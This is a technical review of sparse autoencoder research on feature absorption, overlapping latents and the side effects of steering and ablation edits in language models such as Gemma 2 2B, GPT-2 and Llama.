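The metric probably underestimates absorption, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It misses words on which a main latent still fires weakly and words whose first letter is represented by several latents together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Attention has already copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so ablating a latent at the word no longer affects the answer, even if the word's latents still show absorption.

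Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, replace the ablations with a calculation that works at any layer. Let p be the probe's unit-length direction. For each word, they add up z_j(d_j·p) over the main latents to get M, and over the other active latents with positive contributions to get A. The score is

A/(A + M)

if M is less than h·p, and zero otherwise. It includes partial absorption and absorption by several latents, but it may also include ordinary interference. By default, every positive contribution counts toward A, however small the overlap. Suppose 59 latents with random directions fire as strongly as the main latent. About half have a positive overlap with the probe, and together they contribute about 0.5. That is close to the 0.60 from latent 6510. The negative contributions would roughly cancel this, but the score leaves them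 out.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, it was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends in their own autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. The effect of width makes sense, because a wider dictionary has room for more latents that respond to a single word, and each of these can absorb the feature for the word's first letter.

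Absorption rates can be high. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. An architecture designed to reduce absorption had a rate of 0.05.

Neither trend holds everywhere. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained dictionaries with 24,576 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. Their absorption score counts up to three latents per word. Each must overlap with the probe by at least 0.1, and together they must account for at least 40% of the probe's reading. Besides first letters, they tested ten families of concepts with 4 to 16 members each.

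| Average absorption in GPT-2 | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letters, TopK | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| First letters, BatchTopK | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| Concept families, TopK | 49.2% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Concept families, BatchTopK | 48.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |

Here, first-letter absorption rose with the number of active latents, the opposite of the trend in Gemma 2 2B. The rise may consist mostly of partial absorption. When Dalili and Mahdavi counted only words on which all the main latents were inactive, and accepted absorbing latents with overlaps as low as 0.025, the TopK rates were 22.0%, 22.8% and 17.8%. Width did not have a consistent effect either. At an L0 of 60, doubling the number of latents from 12,288 to 24,576 hardly changed first-letter absorption for TopK but reduced it from 18.5% to 9.1% for BatchTopK.

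The high rates for concept families matter more for practical edits because they suggest that absorption is not limited to spelling. But they are less precise. The TopK figure at an L0 of 120 has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across three training runs. It is also unclear how much absorption scores vary between repeated measurements of the same dictionary. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked this for other SAEBench scores but left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific failure, not overall quality.

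### Two editing errors

The two-feature model shows how complete absorption affects edits. Each cell below gives the parent and child readouts, in that order, along w_1 and w_2.

| Edit | Only the parent present | Both present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ablate the general latent | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Ablate the specific latent | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ablate both latents | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Steer by −1 along the general latent | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

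Ablating the general latent fails to remove the parent feature where the child feature is also present, and ablating the specific latent removes both features there. Ablating both latents removes the parent everywhere but also removes the child, so no combination of ablations removes the parent everywhere and keeps the child. Steering by −1 along the general latent's direction achieves this, but it also pushes the parent's readout to −1 on text that contains neither feature. Removing only the child requires ablating the specific latent and clamping the general latent to 1 on the same inputs.

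The "short" experiment demonstrates the second error, because ablating a latent that seems to represent one word also damaged the model's knowledge of that word's first letter. The first error can be shown without an experiment, since ablating latent 6510 has no effect on "short" even though the model still represents and uses the S.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change a word's first letter in the model's answer. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average value on words that start with that letter. At layers 7 to 9, this edit often produced the new letter when they used the best dictionaries, but it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. It also worked better with dictionaries of 16,384 latents than with those of 65,536. Both results fit absorption, which leaves the true letter in place on some words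 and was more common in the wider dictionaries. However, the wider dictionaries' letter latents were also worse classifiers, and the researchers did not check whether the edit failed on the absorbed words.

Similar errors could affect edits aimed at gender. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the dictionary with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on Lily or Sue, which had separate latents. Ablating the general latent to remove gender information would therefore miss the gender information in these two names, while ablating the Lily latent would probably remove her gender as well as her name.

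Steering along a specific direction can also have a general effect. Zhang and colleagues added directions for categories and their members to layer 6 of the small model Pythia-160M. In the median case, adding a member's direction raised the logit of its category, relative to other categories, as much as adding the category's own direction did. Random directions had a smaller effect, and subtracting the category direction had the opposite effect from adding it.

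### Testing the six predictions

The size prediction holds for "short" if the calculation includes the latent's activation and uses the probe as the readout. Multiplying strength by overlap correctly shows that latent 1085 contributes as much to the first letter on "short" as latent 6510 does elsewhere. The prediction about orthogonality also holds, since making latent 1085 orthogonal to the probe removed the side effect on spelling. However, both results rely on overlap with a readout that the researchers estimated from labeled words. Overlaps between latents in the dictionary would not have been enough to predict them.

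Under full absorption in the two-feature model, steering has asymmetric side effects, even though the overlap between the two latents is symmetric. Their unit-length decoder directions have an overlap of 0.71. Steering at strength 1 along the specific latent raises the parent's readout by 0.71, but steering along the general latent does not change the child's readout.

An experimenter who checks for side effects with the same autoencoder would miss even that one. The inner product of the general latent's encoder direction with the specific latent's decoder direction is

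(w_1 − δw_2)·(w_2 + δw_1) = δ − δ = 0

Steering along the specific latent therefore changes the parent's readout but not the general latent's activation. Absorption could be one reason Costa and Tolooshams found encoders that largely canceled the overlap between decoder directions.

Measuring crowding does not detect absorption either. Suppose two word latents have each absorbed the letter S, so that each has an overlap of 0.12 with the S direction, and are otherwise orthogonal. Their overlap with each other is 0.12² = 0.014, less than that of a typical random pair. Hundreds of word latents could share the first-letter direction without looking crowded, and ablating any one of them could damage spelling.

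The threshold prediction is based on the assumption that a latent stays inactive when the interference it receives is too small to exceed its bias. In absorption, the general latent is inactive because its encoder subtracts the specific feature's direction, even though the general feature is present at full strength. An inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that its feature is absent.

Constancy is harder to judge. Ablating latent 6510 affects only the S-words where it fires, which is consistent with the overlap account. A fair test would be to steer along latent 6510 at the same strength on "short" and on words where it normally fires. If later layers use the first letter the same way in both cases, the effects should match.

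### Finding absorption before an edit

The bounds on overlap cannot predict absorption. Four features fit into 50 dimensions with no overlap, yet the trained dictionary contained two latents that overlapped strongly. This happened because one feature never occurred without the other in the data. The number of dimensions and the angles between the model's own features do not reflect that pattern.

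Chanin and colleagues suggest that mismatches between a latent's encoder and decoder directions might help to detect absorption. In the two-feature model, full absorption puts each latent's encoder and decoder directions 45 degrees apart. But the mismatch shrinks when the child feature is stronger than the parent. If the child is eight times as strong, the general latent's encoder only has to subtract an eighth of the child's direction to keep the latent from firing, and its cosine with the decoder direction is still 0.99. It would take 64 such children to bring the cosine down to 0.71 (45 degrees). Encoders and decoders can also differ for reasons other than absorption.

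Activations are more informative. Given a probe for a property, one can run the model on a sample of texts and compute z_j(d_j·p) for every active latent, as Karvonen and colleagues do, without making an edit. On "short", this calculation would show that latent 1085 contributes most of the first-letter signal and latent 6510 contributes none. That would reveal both editing errors in advance, but the method only works for properties that someone has thought to label.

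Comparing two dictionaries requires no labels. Suvorikova and colleagues match latents by how similarly they fire and weight each latent by its mean squared activation. They analyze an idealized case in which one dictionary keeps a general and a specific latent separate, while in the other the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. The best match then assigns a share φ of the general latent's weight to the absorbing latent, where φ is the share of the general latent's squared activation lost to absorption. In the experiment with four features, φ would be 20%. If the Jacobian is constant, ablating the general latent in the second dictionary would have 80% of the mean squared effect it has in the first. The method needs a dictionary in which the general latent is still intact. The exact result also covers only these two pairs of latents, whereas a full dictionary has thousands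 of others that could affect the matching.

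## Dictionaries trained under controlled conditions

Much of the overlap between latents comes from how researchers train autoencoders, so changing the training can reduce it. Researchers can use synthetic data, where they choose the true features, to find out what causes overlap and which latents are wrong. Testing whether less overlap means fewer side effects from edits requires experiments on language models, and so far the evidence that it does is weak.

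### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained autoencoders on synthetic data with known features. Their smallest example has five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of features present per input, is 2. Feature 1 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each gained a component along feature 1's direction, even though training started from the correct solution. When feature 1 instead tended to occur without the others, that component was negative.

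Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the squared error rewards this mixing. Their proof uses two orthogonal features and two latents, only one of which can fire on each input. Suppose each feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs, both occur together on another 20%, and their strength is always 1. With correct latents, the reconstruction misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.20. If latent 1 instead points at an angle θ from feature 1 toward feature 2, and fires whenever feature 1 is present, the average error is

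0.2 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ)

This is smallest at about 32 degrees, where it equals 0.076. At that angle, the two latents overlap by 0.53 even though the features are orthogonal, and steering along latent 1 at strength 1 also raises feature 2 by 0.53.

The same thing happened in a larger example with 50 features, 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Choosing between the two by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 distorted all of them. Many latents stayed wrong when L0 started too low and was raised to the correct value during training, but not when it started too high and was lowered.

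In these experiments, the mean absolute overlap between latents was lowest at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest using mean overlap to choose L0 for language models, where the true value is unknown. In the dictionaries with 32,768 latents that they trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, mean overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probes also worked best at roughly that L0. For layer 5 of Gemma, the curve was almost flat over a wide range above that point, so mean overlap is more useful for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100, which makes them too sparse by this standard.

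Mean overlap is a poor measure of crowding, because a dictionary could have a low mean and still contain many groups of nearly identical latents. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute overlap of 0.017. If every latent in a dictionary of 32,768 also had ten neighbors with an overlap of 0.8, the mean would rise by only about 0.0002.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that mixed latents may explain why steering often disappoints, since one edit would change many correlated features at once. They did not test this explanation. Their synthetic data has no later layers that could respond to an edit, and they measured only overlap and probe accuracy on the language models.

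### Too few latents

Correlated features also mix when a dictionary is too narrow, an effect called feature hedging. If a feature has no latent of its own but often occurs with one that does, adding some of the first feature's direction to the second feature's latent reduces the average error. Unlike absorption, hedging does not require one feature to imply the other.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 25 latents on their 50 features. The 25 most frequent features have a true L0 of 7.6, and mean overlap was again lowest near that value. But even there, the latents contained parts of features that had no latent of their own, so the lowest overlap at a given width does not guarantee correct latents.

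Hedging causes edits to unintentionally change features that are missing from the dictionary. If a latent contains 0.3 of a missing feature's direction, steering along that latent at strength 1 raises the missing feature by 0.3. Comparing latents cannot reveal this change, just as it cannot reveal changes to features in the error term. Widening the dictionary can give the missing feature its own latent, but it may also increase absorption.

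### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Ablating a latent may not work even when its direction almost perfectly matches a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 features and dropped the other ten. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each feature to the latent with the largest absolute overlap. An overlap of at least 0.90 counted as recovery.

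For each of the 22 features, Bal then made two edits and ran the rest of the network:

- Ablation: present the feature alone, set its matched latent to zero, and divide the drop in the feature's output by the average change in the other outputs.
- Steering: use inputs without the feature, turn on the latent with the correct sign, and compare the rise in the feature's output with the changes in the others.

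In the first run, two of the 22 matched latents never fired in an autoencoder with four active latents per input. In a worse autoencoder with 13 active latents, 17 of the 22 never fired. Bal identifies only one of these 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold, although the abstract describes them as 77% of the features that passed. The 77% is actually a share of all 22 matched pairs. After Bal made the training deterministic, the better autoencoder recovered all 22 features, and two of the matched latents again never fired. The worse one recovered 18, three of which were matched to latents that never fired. In the earlier experiments, the same settings had recovered only about 11% of the 22 features, so these rates depend heavily on the training run.

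The silent matches in the better autoencoder had overlaps above 0.999 with their features and came from pairs of features that point in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had an overlap of −0.9998, and one latent matched both. The latent fired on every input that contained feature 1, and ablating it removed that feature with little effect on the others. On inputs with feature 8, the latent's value before the ReLU was negative, so the ReLU set it to zero and ablating the latent had no effect. But steering along the latent with a negative sign raised feature 8 about 310 times as much as the average other output.

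A latent can therefore be useless for ablating a feature but very effective for steering toward it. Features 1 and 8 share a latent, so no pair of latents in the dictionary would reveal the interference between them. On an input with feature 8, steering toward feature 1 would suppress feature 8 by about the same amount. Bal did not test inputs with several features active at once, where this would matter most.

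The six predictions also rely on an assumption built into the toy network, whose output layer reads each feature along the same direction that the first layer writes and then applies a ReLU. The experiment can show what goes wrong in an autoencoder under this assumption, but not whether the later layers of a language model read features this way.

Bal checked a real dictionary, a published autoencoder for the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight prompts that contained the concept and eight that did not, then estimated the concept's direction from the difference in average activations at the final token. Because these directions are rough estimates, Bal lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts met it, but the latent matched to one of them never fired on the prompts that contained the concept.

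One in seven is 14%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The latent might also have fired at earlier tokens. Among the seven, ablation typically affected the target concept's words 1.6 times as much as other concepts' words, compared with 134 times in the better toy autoencoder. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. That latent may have several meanings, or the estimated directions may share something unrelated to the concepts.

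### What an overlap penalty changes

Researchers can also reduce overlap between latents by penalizing it in the training loss. If the overlap came from absorption or mixing, the penalty could bring the latents closer to the model's features. But if the features themselves overlap, it pushes the latents away from them.

Suppose the model has two features w_1 and w_2 with an overlap of 0.5, and a penalty makes their latents orthogonal by turning each outward by 15 degrees. The table gives the change in feature 2 after steering toward feature 1 at strength 1.

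| Direction used for steering | Overlap with latent 2 | Change if later layers read along w_2 | Change if their readout cancels the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_1, no penalty | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Latent 1, with penalty | 0 | 0.26 | −0.30 |

If later layers read along w_2, the penalty halves the side effect. If they already compensate for the overlap, the penalty creates a side effect. In both cases, the dictionary's zero overlap wrongly predicts no side effect, because training an autoencoder does not change the language model.

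*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalizes large overlaps between latents. According to *MetaSAEs* (2026), it compares latents within chunks of the dictionary, which avoids computing every pair. Korznikov and colleagues report 65% less absorption, 15% less merging of independent features, and 9% more distinct features than with ordinary autoencoders. Scores for removing spurious correlations rose by 6%. This was the smallest gain and the only one measured by editing, in this case by ablating latents.

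*MetaSAEs* instead trains a second autoencoder to rebuild each latent's direction from a few shared components, and penalizes the first autoencoder when the second succeeds. This discourages latents that blend several concepts without forcing every pair of latents apart. The paper evaluates the penalty by how often latents fire together and how easy they are to interpret, which does not show whether edits improved.

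### A direct test of edits

Miller and colleagues varied an overlap penalty and measured edits to a model's output. They started with a dictionary of 65,536 latents for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with 20 active per token. They trained four versions on math problems, one with no penalty and three with increasingly strong penalties. They then froze each dictionary's decoder, placed the autoencoder inside the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it.

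The test swapped names in arithmetic problems. Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for male first names and inserted each name into 30 problems. They then turned off that name's latent and turned on another name's, which gave 3,960 edits. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without a penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest one. The old name almost always disappeared, whatever the penalty, and arithmetic accuracy did not change significantly. In Llama 3.2 1B, a stronger penalty also made the new name appear more often.

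This shows that the intended edit worked more often, but not whether it had fewer side effects. Miller and colleagues measured side effects in two other ways. They calculated the share of the original answer's tokens that survived in the same order in the edited answer, and they compared how often each latent fired in the two answers.

| Penalty | Original text preserved (higher is better) | Change in latent use (lower is better) |
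|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

Overlap fell with each increase in the penalty, but both measures of side effects were worse with the two weaker penalties than with none, and only slightly better with the strongest. Results for animals and locations were also mixed. For animals, the strongest penalty preserved more of the text (0.819 against 0.761) but made no clear difference to latent use. For locations, the change in latent use fell from 0.236 to 0.182, while the amount of text preserved hardly changed.

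The published error ranges cover variation between test examples but not between training runs. Since each penalty has only one main run on Gemma, chance differences in training could explain both the worse results with weak penalties and the small gain with the strongest. Besides changing overlap, the strongest penalty also reduced the number of latents in use by about a third.

The fine-tuning limits the result further. Because the model adapted to the dictionary, its later layers could learn to read along the new directions, an advantage that an autoencoder trained on an unchanged model lacks. The edits were also easy to isolate because a person's name has no bearing on the arithmetic. Miller and colleagues point out this limitation.

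### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder reduces absorption without penalizing overlap. It trains several nested dictionaries together. The smallest contains only the first latents, and each larger one adds more, up to the full dictionary. Each has to reconstruct the activations on its own. A small dictionary is too small to include a latent for "short", so its "starts with S" latent has to fire on that word. The larger dictionaries contain the same general latent, which makes a later, more specific latent less likely to take over its direction.

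This architecture had about a tenth of the usual absorption rate in the comparison by Bussmann and colleagues. Less absorption should make ablating a general latent more complete and ablating a specific one more selective. But the inner dictionaries are narrow, which could increase hedging, and a general latent may pick up parts of features that often occur with it. A lower absorption score alone therefore cannot show whether edits have improved overall.

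### The reliability of selectivity scores

SAEBench, the set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, includes two that could help to settle this. Both ablate latents and measure the effect on probes:

- Targeted probe perturbation is the kind of test that Leask and colleagues used on dictionaries of different sizes. It compares the damage to one class's probe with the damage to the others.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as examples in which all doctors are men. It ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

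Both tests measure probes, so they cover changes in readouts but not in the model's answers. Chanin also found them unreliable. One check ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary with different random seeds to find how large a difference between two single runs must be to be meaningful.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted perturbation, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |
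| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.706 | 0.004 |

These figures make the 6% improvement for the overlap penalty hard to interpret. If the 6% is relative, it adds about 0.01 to a score of 0.174, which is well within the noise of a single run. If it means six percentage points, it would exceed the noise with 10 latents but not with 500. Averaging over several runs or dictionaries would make smaller differences detectable.

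Besides being noisy, the scores for targeted perturbation and spurious correlation removal both fell as training progressed when 500 latents were ablated, which would imply that training makes a dictionary worse. Chanin also ran the tests on 35 autoencoders trained on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. Targeted perturbation scores with 10 latents had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 latents, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

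RAVEL looks more promising for edits. It uses latents to change what the model predicts about one entity, and checks that related predictions stay the same. Its disentanglement score varied little between repeated runs, and it was one of seven measures out of 34 that could detect differences between four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder beyond chance variation. With several settings of the two probe-based tests, a different variant scored best for each of three training seeds. But RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin could not check it against known features.

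### Random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose directions or firing patterns were kept random or nearly random. The restricted autoencoders could still learn their other weights. They scored slightly lower than the fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 vs. 0.72), and slightly higher on a test of causal edits (0.73 vs. 0.72).

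A dictionary that keeps its random directions scored practically the same as a trained one. Random directions already have an average overlap close to the minimum, while the trained dictionary contains families of overlapping latents, so the random dictionary should have scored higher if low overlap were enough for clean edits. Overlap may have made little difference to these edits, or random directions may match the model's features less well, which would cancel the benefit of their lower overlap. The test may also be too easy to separate good directions from bad ones.

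On synthetic data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four architectures recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. In the toy examples by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, an autoencoder with the right width and L0 recovered all the true features. Recovery depends on the number of features, how often each occurs and how they are correlated, and nobody knows which choices resemble a language model. Experiments on synthetic data can therefore prove that a failure is possible and identify its cause, but they cannot measure how common it is in real dictionaries.

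An experimenter could isolate the effect of overlap by training several dictionaries on the same unchanged model, some with a penalty on overlap and some without, and pairing latents from the two groups that fire at the same times. They could then steer with each latent in a pair, adjusting the strength until the intended effects are equal, and check whether the latent with less overlap has smaller side effects.

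## Steering and ablation experiments on single latents

If crowding causes side effects, steering along a latent with close neighbors should disturb more of the model than steering along an isolated one. Duan tested this on four language models without retraining them. Crowding predicted side effects fairly well in GPT-2 small, only weakly in Gemma 2 2B, and not in Pythia-70M. In other experiments, the effect of editing one latent often changed with the context. Comparing dictionary directions cannot reveal this dependence on context.

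### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan took 300 latents per model from published dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out those that almost never or almost always fire. The test passages were 48-token excerpts from Wikipedia. For each latent, Duan used 16 that activated it strongly, 16 random ones, and 16 that activated it weakly or not at all. The edit added the latent's decoder direction at the final token, with α = 1.

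Two scores describe the result. Stability compares each context's logit change Δℓ_i with Δℓ̄ (the average over all contexts):

stability = average of |cos(Δℓ_i, Δℓ̄)|

A signed version omits the absolute value, so opposite effects in different contexts lower it. The other score, collateral, uses a second dictionary one to four layers later. If Δu_ij is the change in downstream latent j in context i, then

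collateral = (average number of latents with |Δu_ij| > 0.05) / (average length of Δℓ_i)

The count covers only a fixed panel of frequently active latents. Dividing it by the size of the logit change makes strong and weak edits easier to compare.

Before steering, Duan computed several kinds of statistics for each latent:

- Geometry: crowding, the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, and the cosine between them.
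- Direct effect on the logits: how much the decoder direction would change the logits if it skipped the remaining layers.
- Co-activation: how many other latents fire at the same time, and how evenly.
- Activation: how often and how strongly the latent fires.

Duan then fit a linear regression to predict the scores from these statistics on four fifths of the latents and tested it on the rest. The results are rank correlations, which are 1 when the predicted and measured orders agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

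### Crowding in four models

In GPT-2, crowding was the best single predictor of the number of changed downstream latents. The correlation was 0.466, so crowding accounts for about a fifth of the variation in rank. In Pythia and Llama, the best predictor of this number was the direct effect on the logits (0.391 and 0.464, respectively). In Gemma, the strongest correlation was between encoder length and signed stability (0.350).

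The table shows how well different sets of statistics predicted the number of changed latents in the held-out fifths, before that number was divided by the size of the logit change.

| Statistics used | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding only | 0.433 | −0.054 | 0.172 | not reported |
| All geometry | 0.512 | 0.087 | 0.329 | 0.540 |
| Direct effect on the logits | 0.056 | 0.588 | −0.039 | 0.511 |
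| Activation strength | 0.301 | 0.019 | 0.293 | 0.247 |
| Everything except activation strength | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.381 | 0.631 |

A lack of crowding cannot explain the failure in Pythia, where the sampled latents had an average crowding of 0.37. That is nearly the same as in GPT-2 (0.39) and higher than in Llama (0.26) or Gemma (0.18). In a random dictionary of GPT-2's shape, a latent's overlap with its nearest neighbor would be only about 0.15.

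The location of the second dictionary might explain this. In Pythia, Duan measured collateral after the last layer, where the latents may mostly reflect the next-token prediction. If so, a direction with a large direct effect on the logits would change many of those latents. In GPT-2, two layers follow the point of measurement.

Differences in decoder length are a simpler explanation for Llama's high geometry score. Llama's decoder directions vary in length, whereas those in the other three dictionaries all have the same length, so adding each direction once makes a stronger edit for some latents than for others. Decoder length correlated with the size of the logit change (0.727) and with the number of changed latents (0.414). After Duan divided the number of changed latents by the size of the logit change, geometry's score fell from 0.540 to 0.274. The Llama results therefore support the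 prediction that stronger edits have larger effects, but provide little evidence about crowding.

Crowding was also the best single predictor of stability in GPT-2 and Pythia. In Pythia, more crowded latents had less consistent effects (a correlation of −0.360), contrary to the constancy prediction. Thresholds could explain this if a latent's neighbors are close to firing in some contexts but not others. Crowded latents may also share some other property that makes their effects inconsistent.

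### Choosing cleaner latents

Even without knowing the cause, someone choosing a latent to steer with could use these statistics to avoid the worst ones. To test this, Duan trained a regression on some of the latents to predict a combined score for high stability and low collateral. Duan then used it to rank the remaining latents and compared the top ones ("clean") with the bottom ones ("messy") on new passages. To make the comparison fairer, Duan excluded latents with an unusually large or small predicted effect.

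| Model and statistics used | Latents per group | Stability, clean vs. messy | Collateral, clean vs. messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, geometry | 32 | 0.610 vs. 0.538 (p < 0.001) | 3.49 vs. 4.01 (p = 0.020) |
| Pythia, all except activation strength | 30 | 0.879 vs. 0.803 (p < 0.001) | 0.682 vs. 0.707 (p = 0.62) |
| Gemma, all except activation strength | 25 | 0.174 vs. 0.214 (p = 0.13) | 0.433 vs. 0.450 (p = 0.002) |
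| Llama, all except activation strength | 25 | 0.220 vs. 0.212 (p = 0.28) | 0.209 vs. 0.281 (p < 0.001) |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, but its 13% reduction in collateral was not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple comparisons. Llama had the largest reduction, 26%, which was significant under that correction, and its two groups had logit changes of about the same size. Gemma's reduction was reliable but only 4%, and part of it could be because the clean group's edits changed the logits slightly more.

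Geometry alone was less useful outside GPT-2. It made no significant difference to collateral in Pythia or Gemma. In Llama it reduced collateral from 0.267 to 0.221, but this reduction was not significant after correction.

Duan also compared GPT-2's groups at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2. The clean latents were more stable at all three strengths, but at strength 2 they no longer had significantly less collateral. The overlap account can explain this. Suppose a downstream latent is already firing and its readout has unit length. To change its activation by 0.05, an edit needs an overlap of 0.1 at strength 0.5 but only 0.025 at strength 2. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, random directions typically overlap by 0.036, so at strength 2 many unrelated latents would also pass the cutoff. A few close neighbors would then make less difference to the count.

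Duan's edits hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. The average KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering was at most 0.007, where zero means they are identical. Practical edits are often much stronger, and a latent that seems to cause little interference at this strength may cause more at ten times its normal maximum.

### A wider dictionary for the same model

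The four models differ in size, architecture and type of dictionary, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. For Llama, Duan repeated the experiment and changed only the size of the dictionaries, from 32,000 latents to about 128,000. The statistics still predicted the scores, but their average advantage over activation strength fell from 0.386 to 0.266.

Choosing latents worked less well. With all the statistics except activation strength, collateral was 0.248 in the clean group and 0.293 in the messy one, which was no longer a significant difference (p = 0.09). With geometry alone, collateral was slightly higher in the clean group than in the messy one (0.270 vs. 0.254), but this could easily be due to chance. Choosing by direct effect on the logits now yielded more stable latents, which it had not reliably done in the narrower dictionary.

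Feature splitting may have contributed, since a wider dictionary can represent one downstream change as several. But Duan widened both the dictionary that supplied the steering directions and the one used to measure collateral changes, so the comparison can't separate a change in the edits from a change in how Duan counted their effects.

### Correlations across latents and causes

Each steering run is a controlled experiment. The model processes the same passage with and without the edit, so the edit must have caused any difference. But the comparison between crowded and isolated latents is observational, because crowding was not assigned at random. In GPT-2, activation strength also predicted collateral, and crowded latents may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Duan adjusted the stability scores for the size of the edit's effect and the latent's normal activation, but did not adjust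 the collateral counts for them.

The count also doesn't show whether the downstream latents that changed were the edited latent's neighbors, information that could help test the overlap account more directly. It doesn't separate intended changes from side effects, so the edited latent's own counterpart in the second dictionary can be counted as a side effect. It also excludes changes to rarely active latents outside the panel and to features that the second dictionary doesn't represent.

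A stronger test would compare how a single edit changes many other latents. If overlap causes the changes, the latents closest to the edited one should change most, in proportion to their overlap with it. This comparison would hold the edited latent's frequency, strength and effect on the logits fixed. Editing each latent in a pair would also test whether the effect is symmetric. An experimenter could then remove one neighbor's direction from the edit and check whether the effect on that neighbor disappears while the effects on other neighbors remain.

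### The same edit in different contexts

Constancy is easier to test because it only requires repeating an edit. In Duan's experiment, stability averaged 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia, 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2, and about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama. Signed stability in Gemma was 0.07 to 0.10, so the logits often moved against their average direction.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ablation. They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they compared the logits before and after ablation in up to 64 contexts where it fired. Ablating a latent always moves the activation along the same line, so any difference between contexts in the direction of the logit change must come from the later layers.

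They scaled every logit change to unit length and averaged the cosine between the changes for pairs of contexts. They counted an average of at least 0.80 as one shared direction. They also looked for weaker patterns, such as effects that lie mostly within a space of a few dimensions.

One group of latents came from RAVEL, where editing them should change the country the model associates with a city.

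| Dictionary | Latents with enough data | One shared direction | Other low-dimensional patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) |

Fewer than one latent in 400 had a single shared direction. The other group was 239 latents that fired reliably during tasks such as translating a word or copying one from earlier in the prompt. Only three of them had a single shared direction.

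If all the logit changes have the same size, Duan's signed stability is roughly the square root of the average cosine between pairs of changes, the score used by Hoang and colleagues. Their cutoff of 0.80 therefore corresponds to a stability of about 0.89, which is higher than the average for any of Duan's groups, so a latent can miss the cutoff and still have a fairly consistent effect. Most of the latents in both groups either had diffuse effects or fit none of the patterns, and fitting none of the patterns does not prove that a latent's effects are random.

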